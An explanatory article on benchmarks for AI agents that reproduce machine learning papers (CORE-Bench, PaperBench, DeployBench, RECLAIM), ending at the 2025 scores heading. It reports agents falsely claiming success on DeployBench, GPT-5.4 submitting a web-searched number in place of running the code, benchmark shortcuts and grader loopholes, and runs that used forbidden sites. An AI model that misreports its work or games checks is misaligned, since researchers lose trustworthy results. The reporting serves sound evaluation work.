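# AI agents reproducing published machine learning results

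## What reproducing a machine learning result involves

Most machine learning papers report experiments in which researchers build or adapt a model, measure its performance on a test, and use the resulting number to support their argument. Reproducing the result means running the experiment oneself and getting the same number within a stated margin. Copying the number from the paper, or from a results file released with the code, does not count. People used to do all of this work themselves, but since about 2024 researchers have also given it to AI agents, which are language models that can operate a computer, and have built tests to measure how often the agents succeed.

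How much work a reproduction takes depends on which artifacts the authors released with the paper: code, data, and trained weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). If all three are public, reproducing the result means running the released code on the released data. If the code is public but the weights are not, the model has to be retrained first. If there is no code, the method has to be reimplemented, which means writing the program from the paper's description. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS conference, uses the same division. Among 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, its automated check found code, data and weights for 33%, no weights for 44% and no code for 13%; the rest had inaccessible artifacts or reported no experiments.

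Rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it, so Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, see real value in reimplementing a method from its description. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, describe a trade-off. The same code on the same data is more likely to give the same number, but that number may be wrong, while agreement from new code and new data gives more reason to trust the method.

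Sources use "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) even swapped its own definitions, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. ACM now calls a result "reproduced" if it was obtained with the authors' artifacts and "replicated" if it was obtained without them. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) does not distinguish between the two words. Used this broadly, "reproduction" covers rerunning, retraining and reimplementing.

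### One paper from start to finish

SharpZO, one of the papers in RECLAIM, adapts a vision-language model, which matches pictures with text, by tuning its prompt using only forward passes. This means running the model and looking at its output, without the backward computation that training normally requires. Someone reproducing the result starts by reading the paper to find the model, data, training procedure and metric. The description of any of these may be vague, and Pineau and colleagues count such vagueness among the main reasons machine learning results can't be reproduced. Selective reporting is harder to spot by reading. If a paper reports only the best of many runs, an honest reproduction will tend to get a worse result.

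The next step is to choose which claim to test. A paper may contain dozens of numbers, and the headline result usually comes from the largest model or the full set of benchmarks. RECLAIM uses the configuration that needs the least compute while still establishing the central claim. For SharpZO, the target result is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, using one version of the model CLIP and sixteen labelled examples per class. The target needs to be fixed in advance, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever number happened to match. It also needs to bear on the central claim, because one can match a minor figure perfectly and learn nothing about that claim. If the claim goes beyond the paper's own experiments, even a perfect match supports less than the abstract states.

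Collecting the artifacts can be difficult. A dataset may be available only on request, and a repository may contain only an outline of the program. Authors may release the data without saying which examples they used for training and which for testing. Problems with data seem to hinder reproduction more than untidy code does. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers and found that good data documentation was associated with success. The quality of code documentation was not, and partly missing code was no great obstacle if the authors had shared the rest.

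The next step is to build the software environment, meaning the operating system and libraries the code runs on. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on rerunning released code, lists common problems: authors leave out the version numbers of their libraries, the new machine has a different type of processor or operating system, or an old library does not work on new hardware.

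Once the environment is set up, a person who has the authors' code must find which script and options produced the target number. The instructions may omit this, and the authors may have changed the code since publication. A person without the code must write a program from the method section, choosing an interpretation wherever the text is ambiguous. After a wrong choice, the program often runs without an error message but gives a worse number.

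Training uses most of the computing, which researchers measure in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). RECLAIM prices an hour on an H100, an Nvidia data-center processor, at $2 and excludes any target that needs more than 96 H100-hours, so by its own estimates no experiment needs more than $192 of GPU time. Papers often omit hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that people choose before training, and finding good values again takes more runs. Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the chance elements of a run, and with the hardware and software versions. This variation can be large enough to change a conclusion when two methods perform similarly.

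A reproduction can also go wrong in evaluation, by scoring the model on the wrong portion of the data or using a metric that has the same name as the paper's but a different formula. Data leakage, where test examples or information from them get into training, inflates the score. If the original experiment had a leak, a reproduction without one will get a lower score than the paper reported, but that score will be more correct.

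The last step is to compare the new result with the published one. If a repeat of SharpZO gives 78.6% and the published value is 79.42%, the gap could come from the seed, the hardware or an error in any earlier step. Deciding whether the result was reproduced requires a tolerance, a limit on how far the new value may lie from the published one, set before the new result is known. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the fault could still lie with either the paper or the attempt.

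### Agents, scaffolds and judges

An agent does all this in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next step until it stops or exhausts its limits. The software that gives the language model its tools, memory and limits is called the scaffold. Common scaffolds include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model, so a score reflects both. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CORE-Bench, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under two scaffolds at the same reasoning setting. The model solved about 95% of the tasks with Codex CLI and 51% with the other scaffold.

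Testers may also set a compute budget, most simply a fixed number of GPU-hours for the agent to use as it chooses. Failed launches then reduce the hours left for the real experiment.

Grading an attempted reproduction is slow. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that a human expert could take tens of hours to grade one attempt at *PaperBench*, a test in which agents reproduce papers without the authors' code. Testers therefore often use a judge, a second language model that reads the agent's code, logs and outputs. To grade the reproduction of a whole paper, the judge may use a rubric, a weighted list of requirements that it marks as passed or failed one at a time. One requirement might be that the agent trained a certain model with the settings in the paper's appendix, and another that the resulting scores show the effect the paper reports. A reproduction is confirmed only when a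 judge or a person, and not just the agent, has found it successful.

### Why researchers want agents to do it

The most obvious reason to use agents is the number of papers. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, far too many to check by hand. Siegel and colleagues expect that authors would use a capable agent to test their own work before publication, and that conference organizers and journal editors would use one to test submissions. NeurIPS gave reproducibility studies an official track in 2026, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* lists AI tools for replicating research among its topics. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran a public challenge called ICML 2026 Open Reproductions until August 2, 2026, to have agents reproduce the major claims of every paper accepted at ICML, another large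 machine learning conference. According to Hugging Face's guide for those agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, many papers come without code or are hard to reproduce even with it.

Researchers also need old results to show that a new method is an improvement. They have to compare it fairly with existing methods, called baselines, which requires getting the baselines to run. Pineau and colleagues point to studies in which newly proposed methods often turned out no better than older ones once someone had tuned the settings more thoroughly. An agent that could set up a baseline overnight would save researchers much of the work of making such comparisons.

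AI developers also use reproduction to measure how much AI research their models can do unaided. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as such a measure under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the corresponding policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out how each company monitors for dangerous capabilities. Reproduction is useful for this because it requires much of the engineering in research and produces a result that can be checked against a published number. But someone else has already chosen the question and found that the method works, so a high score is much stronger evidence that an agent can carry out research than that it can come up with research ideas.

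### How well papers document their work

An agent's chances of reproducing a result depend heavily on what researchers write down and release, and their practices have changed a good deal. Coakley and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read 56,800 papers that appeared at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. For the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, they recorded whether each one included seven items: open code, open datasets, the split of the data into training and test sets, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and the experimental setup. To check the model, they labelled 160 random papers by hand. Its F1 score, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, was above 90% on most items and between about 80% and 86% on data splits, software versions and experimental setup.

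The proportion of papers sharing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the proportion sharing neither fell from 29% to 4%. Most of the change came from code sharing, which rose from 13% to 69%. Open datasets were already common and rose from 68% to 91%. Thorough documentation remains less common. In 2024, 43% of papers covered at least five of the seven items, and only 1.7% covered them all. Several of the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists during the decade, but Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that these sped up improvement, except in descriptions of hardware.

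The model searched the text of each paper for a link to code but did not open the link, so these figures count a paper as having open code even if its repository is empty or broken.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate what share of papers one could reproduce: 28% for 2014 and 64% for 2024. They infer this from the documentation, without testing any of the papers, and the inference leans on two rates from Gundersen and colleagues, who had fully or partly reproduced 6 of 7 papers with shared code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with shared data only (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and 27% shared only data, which gives

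0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%.

Papers with private data add nothing to the sum, and the answer equals the share of papers with both code and data only by coincidence. The larger rate is based on only seven papers, and if one more of them had failed, the same sum would give about 55%. The upward trend is better supported than the level, because the estimate rises as long as both rates are fixed and sharing code helps. Nobody has checked the assumption that the rates stayed fixed for a decade across five conferences.

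### The main tests of agents

The four main tests differ first of all in how much of the authors' material the agent may use.

| Test | What the agent receives | What it must return |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest level) | The authors' code and data, with a README file | Answers to questions about the code's output |
| PaperBench | The paper and clarifications from its authors, without their code | A code repository with one script that regenerates the results |
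| RECLAIM | The paper, any artifacts the authors released, a target result and a GPU-hour budget | Its own measurement of the target result, with the logs and outputs behind it |
| ICML 2026 Open Reproductions | The paper, plus its code repository and project page if they exist | A public logbook with a page for each major claim, plus scripts, logs and other files |

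## Running the authors' released code

An agent that has the authors' code still has to make it run on a new machine and then find the target result in the output. It starts by looking for the right script in a repository that may contain dozens, some of which only work after others have run. Nadgir and colleagues describe a task whose target was a figure about sharing political news. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, traced the figure back to two earlier scripts, ran them and computed the answer from their output. The same model in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, tried to compile a statistics package that the figure didn't need and ran out of time.

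The agent also has to install the libraries the script depends on. Code written for an old version of a library often crashes on the current one, and installing the old version can break something else. File paths also cause trouble, because authors tend to leave folder names from their own computers in the code. In a task on heart measurements, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI found that the script used folders the agent had no permission to open. It redirected the input and output to its working folder and ran the original script.

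Once the code has run, the agent must pick the right number from the output. A drug-research pipeline in the same test produces four values of the AUC, a measure of how well a method ranks its candidates. GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called CORE-Agent computed all four correctly but reported the wrong one.

A mistake like that produces no error message, and agents have long been worse at such problems than at crashes. *SUPER* (2024), an early test from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had 45 tasks built on little-known machine learning repositories, with a median of 14 stars on GitHub. The experiments were tiny, often a single pass over ten examples. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, got 16.3% of the answers right. When the researchers split the tasks into 152 smaller problems, it solved 46.1%. Agents did best when an error message pointed to the fault. They solved 73%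 of the problems about making GPU code run on an ordinary processor and 54% of those about dependencies, but only 38% of those about configuring an experiment and 27% of those about loading the right data. They often skipped reading the relevant code and ran scripts with options that did not exist.

### How CORE-Bench works

Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, all with code in Python or R. The papers come from CodeOcean, a website where authors publish their code and data with a working software environment, in a package called a capsule. Each paper has three tasks, 270 in total, with the same questions but different amounts of help for the agent.

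At the Easy level, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it receives a Dockerfile, which Docker uses to build the software environment, and instructions for using it. The Hard level is closest to what a researcher faces with someone else's repository. The agent does not receive the output, the Dockerfile or the file containing the run command, so it must install the libraries and work out the command itself.

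A typical question is about a model's test accuracy after the tenth round of training, or about a value that appears only in a plot. An agent solves a task only if it answers every question correctly, and each task has at least one question that is hard to guess.

To set the correct answers, Siegel and colleagues ran each capsule three times by hand. They then computed a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one further run should fall 95% of the time:

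mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a constant that depends on n. For three runs t is about 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations to each side. But if all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so for nearly all the other numerical questions the grader accepted only one exact value. This later caused many of its mistakes.

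In CORE-Bench, the correct answer is the number the code produced for the testers, even if the paper reports a different one. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can rerun code.

### The scores from 2024 to 2025

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds, the general-purpose agent AutoGPT and CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT with added hints for these tasks and a check on the format of the answer file. On the 45 papers set aside for testing, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved 60% of the Easy tasks, 58% of the Medium ones and 21% of the Hard ones. AutoGPT with the same model solved 7% of the Hard tasks.

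Agents scored lower on Hard than on Medium largely because they had trouble installing software. They repeatedly tried to install the same library until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 only improved the score of CORE-Agent with GPT-4o from 26% to 31% on the papers used for development. R code was harder than Python, partly because R packages can take much longer to install.

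Scores on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, rose during 2025, with GPT-4.1 reaching 33% and Claude Opus 4.1 reaching 51%. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team, which runs it, announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran it in Claude Code instead, it scored 78% under automatic grading.

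Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting good answers. Some differed from the expected value only by a rounding error, and others were based on a reasonable reading of an unclear question. The HAL team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight affected tasks. It dropped a ninth task because the code had to download a dataset from an address that no longer worked. These changes brought the score to 95%, with two tasks unsolved.

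Changing the scaffold didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The HAL team suggested, without testing either idea, that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed hints help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

### Errors and shortcuts in the tasks

By then agents were solving enough tasks that Nadgir and colleagues examined what the scores meant in a follow-up published in June 2026. They used a language model to search agents' logs for suspicious steps, then read the flagged runs and all the failed ones themselves. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks. Seven had faulty graders, four were impossible to solve, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong answer key, which listed the lowest value on an axis when the question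 asked for the highest.

In 20 tasks, four of which also contained errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. Often the answer was already in a file that came with the code. For one question, an agent had to give the number of counter-arguments of a certain kind, which it could find by counting rows in a data table. For another, it had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess because a common Python plotting library assigns colors in a fixed order.

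Errors in the benchmark make agents' scores too low, and shortcuts make them too high. The manual checks behind the 95% score dealt mainly with errors. On the 20 tasks with shortcuts, a right answer is poor evidence that the agent ran the code. Nobody had noticed most of these problems in 2024 because agents usually got stuck on installation, before they could find a shortcut or reveal errors in the answer key.

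Nadgir and colleagues made CORE-Bench v1.1 by removing 16 tasks, repairing 15 and adding ten. It has 39 tasks: 16 from medicine, 13 from computer science and ten from social science. Its grader tolerates small rounding differences and accepts more than one answer when the code supports several. The researchers also assembled a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from other fields: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science.

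### Scores on the corrected tasks

The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved. In the final comparison, Nadgir and colleagues ran the out-of-field tasks only with Codex CLI.

| Scaffold | Model (reasoning setting) | CORE-Bench v1.1 (39 tasks) | Out-of-field (19 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 (medium) | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.1 (medium) | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 (medium) | 94.9% | 100% |
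| Codex CLI | GPT-5.3-Codex (medium) | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 (low) | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 (medium) | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 (high) | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 97.4% | 100% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 89.7% | – |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 (adaptive) | 92.3% | – |
| OpenCode | Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 82.1% | – |
| OpenCode | Opus 4.6 (none) | 82.1% | – |
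| OpenCode | GPT-5.4 (high) | 84.6% | – |
| CORE-Agent | Opus 4.5 (none) | 82.1% | – |
| CORE-Agent | Opus 4.6 (none) | 100% | – |
| CORE-Agent | GPT-5.4 (medium) | 51.3% | – |

So the scores remained high after the corrections. Most differences near the top are too small to mean much, since one task is worth 2.6 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval around a score of 97.4% runs from about 87% to 99.5%. In four more runs, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI could hand work to as many as nine helper agents at once. These runs scored between 92.3% and 97.4%, with no clear gain from more helpers.

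Agents also scored between 84% and 100% outside the original fields, but the evidence is thin because there were only 19 tasks. The top five agents were statistically indistinguishable, but under the criterion used, even a 28-point gap would have counted as no difference. Nadgir and colleagues had also dropped five faulty tasks after studying what Codex agents got wrong. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but looking for them only among failures tends to raise scores. Still, the results make it unlikely that agents do far worse in new fields.

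In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code scored 93.4% and Codex scored 62.1% on 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. The researchers had picked nearly all of these papers because their results do reproduce.

### Consistency and confidence

Researchers will usually run an agent only once, so it matters whether a second run would give the same verdict. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents, with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in which tasks they solved and in how much text they processed, but five agents are too few to establish a general rule.

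At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. Average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the runs succeeded. No agent's confidence appeared to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so a researcher can't use it to decide which results to check by hand. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number didn't correlate with success, which makes sense if failed commands are a normal part of getting old code to run.

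### What still goes wrong

Nadgir and colleagues looked at 390 runs on v1.1, from ten combinations of model and scaffold, and sorted all 56 failures by cause.

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Ran out of time on repeated repairs | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
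| Could not install a dependency | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ran out of time on a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |

Installation and repair still cause many of the failures, especially in OpenCode, where agents kept trying fixes until time ran out. But the most common single cause is computing or reporting the wrong quantity. This caused two of Codex CLI's three failures, both on the drug-research task. GPT-5.4 picked the wrong one of the four AUCs at high reasoning effort and skipped a data preparation step at medium effort.

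Nearly half the failures occurred with CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 produced 19 of those 26 and Opus 4.6 produced none. GPT-5.4 solved each of those 19 tasks in at least one other scaffold. On the heart-measurement task, CORE-Agent's output format ended the run after eight messages, before the intended analysis had started. In Codex CLI, the same model ran long enough to find the path problem and work around it.

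The scaffold also affected where GPT-5.4 looked for answers. It took the answer from an image of a plot in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, but only 1% with Codex CLI. Across agents, answers read from a figure were right 93% of the time when the code had run cleanly and 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned the original code.

A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving quite different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved 12 of them in only one of the two. It failed one task in both but solved it in Claude Code, so with the best of the three scaffolds for each task it would have solved all 39.

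These comparisons are not entirely fair because CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other three scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, so the extra time may explain why Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5's 36-point gap between these two scaffolds in 2025 also shrank to 8 points on the corrected tasks. The tasks, the grader and the settings may all have contributed to the original gap. Time limits are a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, because CORE-Agent scored lower despite having more time.

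Even updating a scaffold can change the result, so anyone comparing scores needs to know the scaffold's version as well as its name. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex CLI than with version 0.130.0. With the newer version, the agent issued about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text, so it seems to have stopped too early.

### Fixes and rewrites

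When released code crashes, an agent can find the cause and change as little as possible, or abandon the code and write its own version of the analysis. In the runs that Nadgir and colleagues classified, targeted fixes led to the right answer in 95.2% of 269 cases and rewrites in 67.8% of 59 cases. Rewrites accounted for 19 of the 32 failures, although they made up less than a fifth of the cases.

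One likely reason is that the authors' code contains many decisions that aren't in the README, such as which records to drop and in what order to process the rest. Changing a library version doesn't affect these decisions, but an agent that rewrites the analysis has to make them again and may get a plausible number from a slightly different calculation.

On the drug-research task, Opus 4.5 rewrote the pipeline in Claude Code and repaired the original in OpenCode. In Claude Code it could not compile an R package, so it wrote a separate version, which prepared the data differently and gave the wrong value. In OpenCode it resolved the version conflicts one at a time, fixed the lines that failed under a newer version of R, and ran the full original pipeline to the correct answer. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode found a simpler fix. The pipeline needed only one definition from the package it couldn't install,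 so GPT-5.4 wrote a small substitute containing just that definition and left the rest of the pipeline in place.

There is fairly good evidence that differences between papers are not the main reason for the gap between fixes and rewrites. Such differences could matter because an agent may turn to a rewrite after its fixes have failed, which would concentrate rewrites on the worst repositories. But when Nadgir and colleagues looked only at the 26 tasks on which agents had tried both approaches, the gap hardly changed, with 96% success for fixes and 68% for rewrites. Each task had only a few rewrites, however.

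However, the comparison does not hold the agent constant. Codex CLI used targeted fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent only 49%, and CORE-Agent had other weaknesses that could have lowered its success. Two agents on the same task can also face different obstacles, such as a data link that is broken in only one run. Part of the 28-point gap probably comes from weaker agents and worse obstacles. Measuring how much would require stopping agents at the same crash and randomly assigning them to fix the code or rewrite it, which the study did not do. It still seems sensible to tell an agent to keep the original code where it can, and to be more suspicious of a number from a rewrite.

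### The socket path that was too long

One task in the logs includes both a good repair and a bad substitute for a repair. The agent had to reproduce the AUC of a classifier written with PyTorch, a machine learning library. To load data faster, the authors' script started 16 worker processes, which exchange data through Unix sockets, a type of connection between programs on the same machine. A socket's address is a file path of at most 108 bytes. The test setup had placed the agent's workspace so deep in nested folders that the path exceeded this limit, and the data loader crashed.

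The script crashed because the path was too long; the paper's method and data were fine. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI ran the script, saw the crash and found the cause. It then set the number of workers to zero, so that the main program loaded the data itself and needed no sockets. The script finished and gave the right AUC. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in OpenCode both made the same diagnosis and the same change, and Opus 4.6 took only 35 messages. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code also found the fault and computed the correct value, but the 45 minutes ran out before it submitted the answer.

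CORE-Agent added another fault by pointing the data links to the wrong place. Opus 4.6 replaced them with correct ones. It also reduced the number of workers in advance, so it never hit the socket error. GPT-5.4 found that its input folder was empty but did not repair the links. Instead, it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition.

The grader marked this answer wrong because the number was wrong. It compares answers and does not check where they came from, so GPT-5.4 might well have passed if it had copied the right number from the same source. Because agents in this test had full web access, someone has to read the logs to know whether a correct answer came from running the code.

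### Starting from a bare machine

Agents that do well on CORE-Bench can still struggle when the machine needs more preparation. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 papers with their repositories and a fresh Linux machine. For tasks that needed a GPU, the agent also had to install the drivers. Some of the code was more than ten years old, and five tasks required building a custom version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the agent stopped, a hidden program tested the setup by running a shortened version of an experiment from the paper.

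The best model on DeployBench, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 51% of the tasks. It had solved 97.4% of CORE-Bench v1.1. DeployBench used harder machines and a different scaffold, and it allowed only 10 to 60 minutes per task.

Another difference is that a CORE-Bench agent has to answer a question about the output, so it usually knows that it isn't finished until the relevant code has run. A DeployBench agent has to decide for itself what counts as a working setup. Of 181 DeployBench failures across five models, 102 occurred because the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of these it reported success. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex was setting up the code for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. It installed the authors' package, tested it on a toy model it had written, and reported that it was done. The hidden check then ran the authors' training script, which crashed because a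 required library was missing.

Agents made these false reports of success when researchers asked for a status report, whereas the agents with low confidence on CORE-Bench were asked for a probability. The two findings are therefore less contradictory than they seem, but neither kind of answer reliably showed whether the code worked.

On DeployBench, agents read the logs or changed the command after 53% of failed commands in successful runs, against 36% in unsuccessful runs, where they more often waited or tried again. A repair may also require new code. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, depended on parts of a library that no longer exist. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file to connect the old code to the modern equivalent and edited eight other files, after which the original program compiled and passed.

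Recent machine learning code can also be hard to set up. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 44 AI repositories created since the start of 2024. The machines already had GPU drivers, but the agents had to install everything else without altering the authors' code. Many papers with large experiments need training on several GPUs, but the best agent got this working for only 37.5% of the repositories that support it.

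### Papers whose code already ran

All the CORE-Bench results come from papers whose code was known to work. Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 capsules on CodeOcean and kept only those they could run themselves. The code also had to finish within 45 minutes, start from a fairly simple command, give stable results and label its output clearly. DeployBench also excludes papers whose code the researchers could not run.

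This was a sensible way to build a test, because a failure could then count against the agent. But a score of 97% only estimates how often an agent can get working code to work again on another machine, and released code often does not fully reproduce a paper's results. Siegel and colleagues looked at the results of a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Of 28 papers with both code and data, only 18 were completely reproducible, and for six of the others the volunteers failed even after talking to the authors. Nadgir and colleagues ran a randomized trial on 20 papers that had not been screened for working code. For two of those papers, nobody matched the published value, with or without an agent.

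The scores are also weak evidence about how agents handle large experiments. Most of CORE-Bench v1.1 comes from medicine and social science, and the 45-minute limit rules out the long training runs behind many machine learning results. The agent only has to recover a few specific outputs, and doesn't have to notice when the released code differs from the method in the paper.

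## Rebuilding a method from the paper alone

An agent that rebuilds a method without released code has less trouble with old libraries and broken file paths, because it picks its own software. But it can follow the authors' decisions only if the paper mentions them.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the main test of whether agents can rebuild a method from the paper alone. Starace and colleagues built it from 20 ICML 2024 papers that the conference had selected as Spotlights or Orals, a distinction for strong submissions. The papers cover 12 of the conference's topics, from reinforcement learning to language models.

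### What the agent has to do

The agent receives the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities and the testers mark some parts as out of scope. The agent may search the web, but each paper has a list of forbidden sites, which includes the authors' repository and any other reproduction online. The testers searched the logs of all 646 runs for these addresses and checked the matches by hand. They found ten violations and set the scores of those runs to zero.

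The agent must submit a repository with a script called reproduce.sh that regenerates the paper's results. The testers copy the repository to a fresh machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU and run the script there. Only results from this run count. A program will fail if it depends on something the agent installed only on its own machine, and the graders can tell fresh output from result files that the agent had already put in the repository. The testers allowed 12 hours for the script, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few ran full-scale training.

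The 20 papers are probably easier to reproduce than most. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that gave too little detail or that needed several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also excluded papers whose authors seemed unlikely to be able to cooperate, for instance because most of them worked at commercial labs. They then approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help write the grading criteria. An ordinary paper also usually has no addendum from its authors for an agent to use.

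### The rubric

One of the 20 papers introduces functional reward encodings, a method for training a reinforcement learning agent that can take on new tasks without further training. Its rubric starts with a single requirement, that the paper has been reproduced. This splits into broad requirements, such as implementing the necessary methods, and each of those splits again. One branch leads from the model's architecture to its encoder and ends with the small requirement that the encoder rescale the reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into 32 bins.

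The judge grades only the requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, and each one passes or fails. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper. They kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, with 69 in the shortest and 1,963 in the longest.

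There are three kinds of leaf. The examples in the table come from a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when updated.

| Kind | What the judge checks | Example | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | The source code appears to implement the requirement correctly | Code exists to run a certain model on a certain test set and score its predictions | 3,674 |
| Code executed | Running the script carried out the step | The script evaluated one version of the method in every configuration and recorded the scores | 4,076 |
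| Result matched | The output shows a particular result from the paper | The scores show that removing one component makes the predictions worse in every configuration | 566 |

An agent can sometimes match a published result without reproducing the exact numbers. In the last example, removing the component had to lower the agent's scores, but those scores could differ from the published ones.

A rubric could consist entirely of leaves about results, since reproducing a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of leaf so that agents would get credit for partial progress. Fewer than 7% of all leaves concern results, and for the paper on functional reward encodings only 7 out of 437 do.

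The judge sees different files for each kind of leaf. For a result leaf, it sees the script, the log and the output files but not the source code. A program that outputs a plausible number without computing it might therefore pass a result leaf, although it should fail the corresponding code leaf. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such loopholes.

### How an attempt without results can score well

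Each requirement has a weight that reflects its importance to the paper, however hard or easy it is to meet. A leaf scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores one level down, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights. The score at the top is the paper's score.

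Suppose an invented paper presents a way to shrink image classifiers. Its rubric has three branches, and an agent submits the following attempt.

| Branch (weight) | Leaf | Kind | Weight | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | Code for the shrinking step | Code written | 1 | Yes |
| Method (2) | Code for training | Code written | 1 | Yes |
| Main experiment (2) | Code that tests the smaller model | Code written | 1 | Yes |
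| Main experiment (2) | The test ran and recorded accuracy | Code executed | 1 | Yes |
| Main experiment (2) | The smaller model is almost as accurate as the original | Result matched | 2 | No |
| Comparison (1) | Code for an older method | Code written | 1 | Yes |
| Comparison (1) | The comparison ran | Code executed | 1 | No |
| Comparison (1) | The new method beats the older one | Result matched | 2 | No |

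The method branch scores 2/2 = 1, the main experiment (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the comparison (1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The whole attempt scores

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.65.

The agent scores 65% without reproducing a single result, even though each result has twice the weight of the leaves beside it. It would still score 55% if it had written the same code but run none of it. A PaperBench score therefore measures how much of the work an agent did, not the share of a paper's findings it reproduced.

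### The scores in 2025

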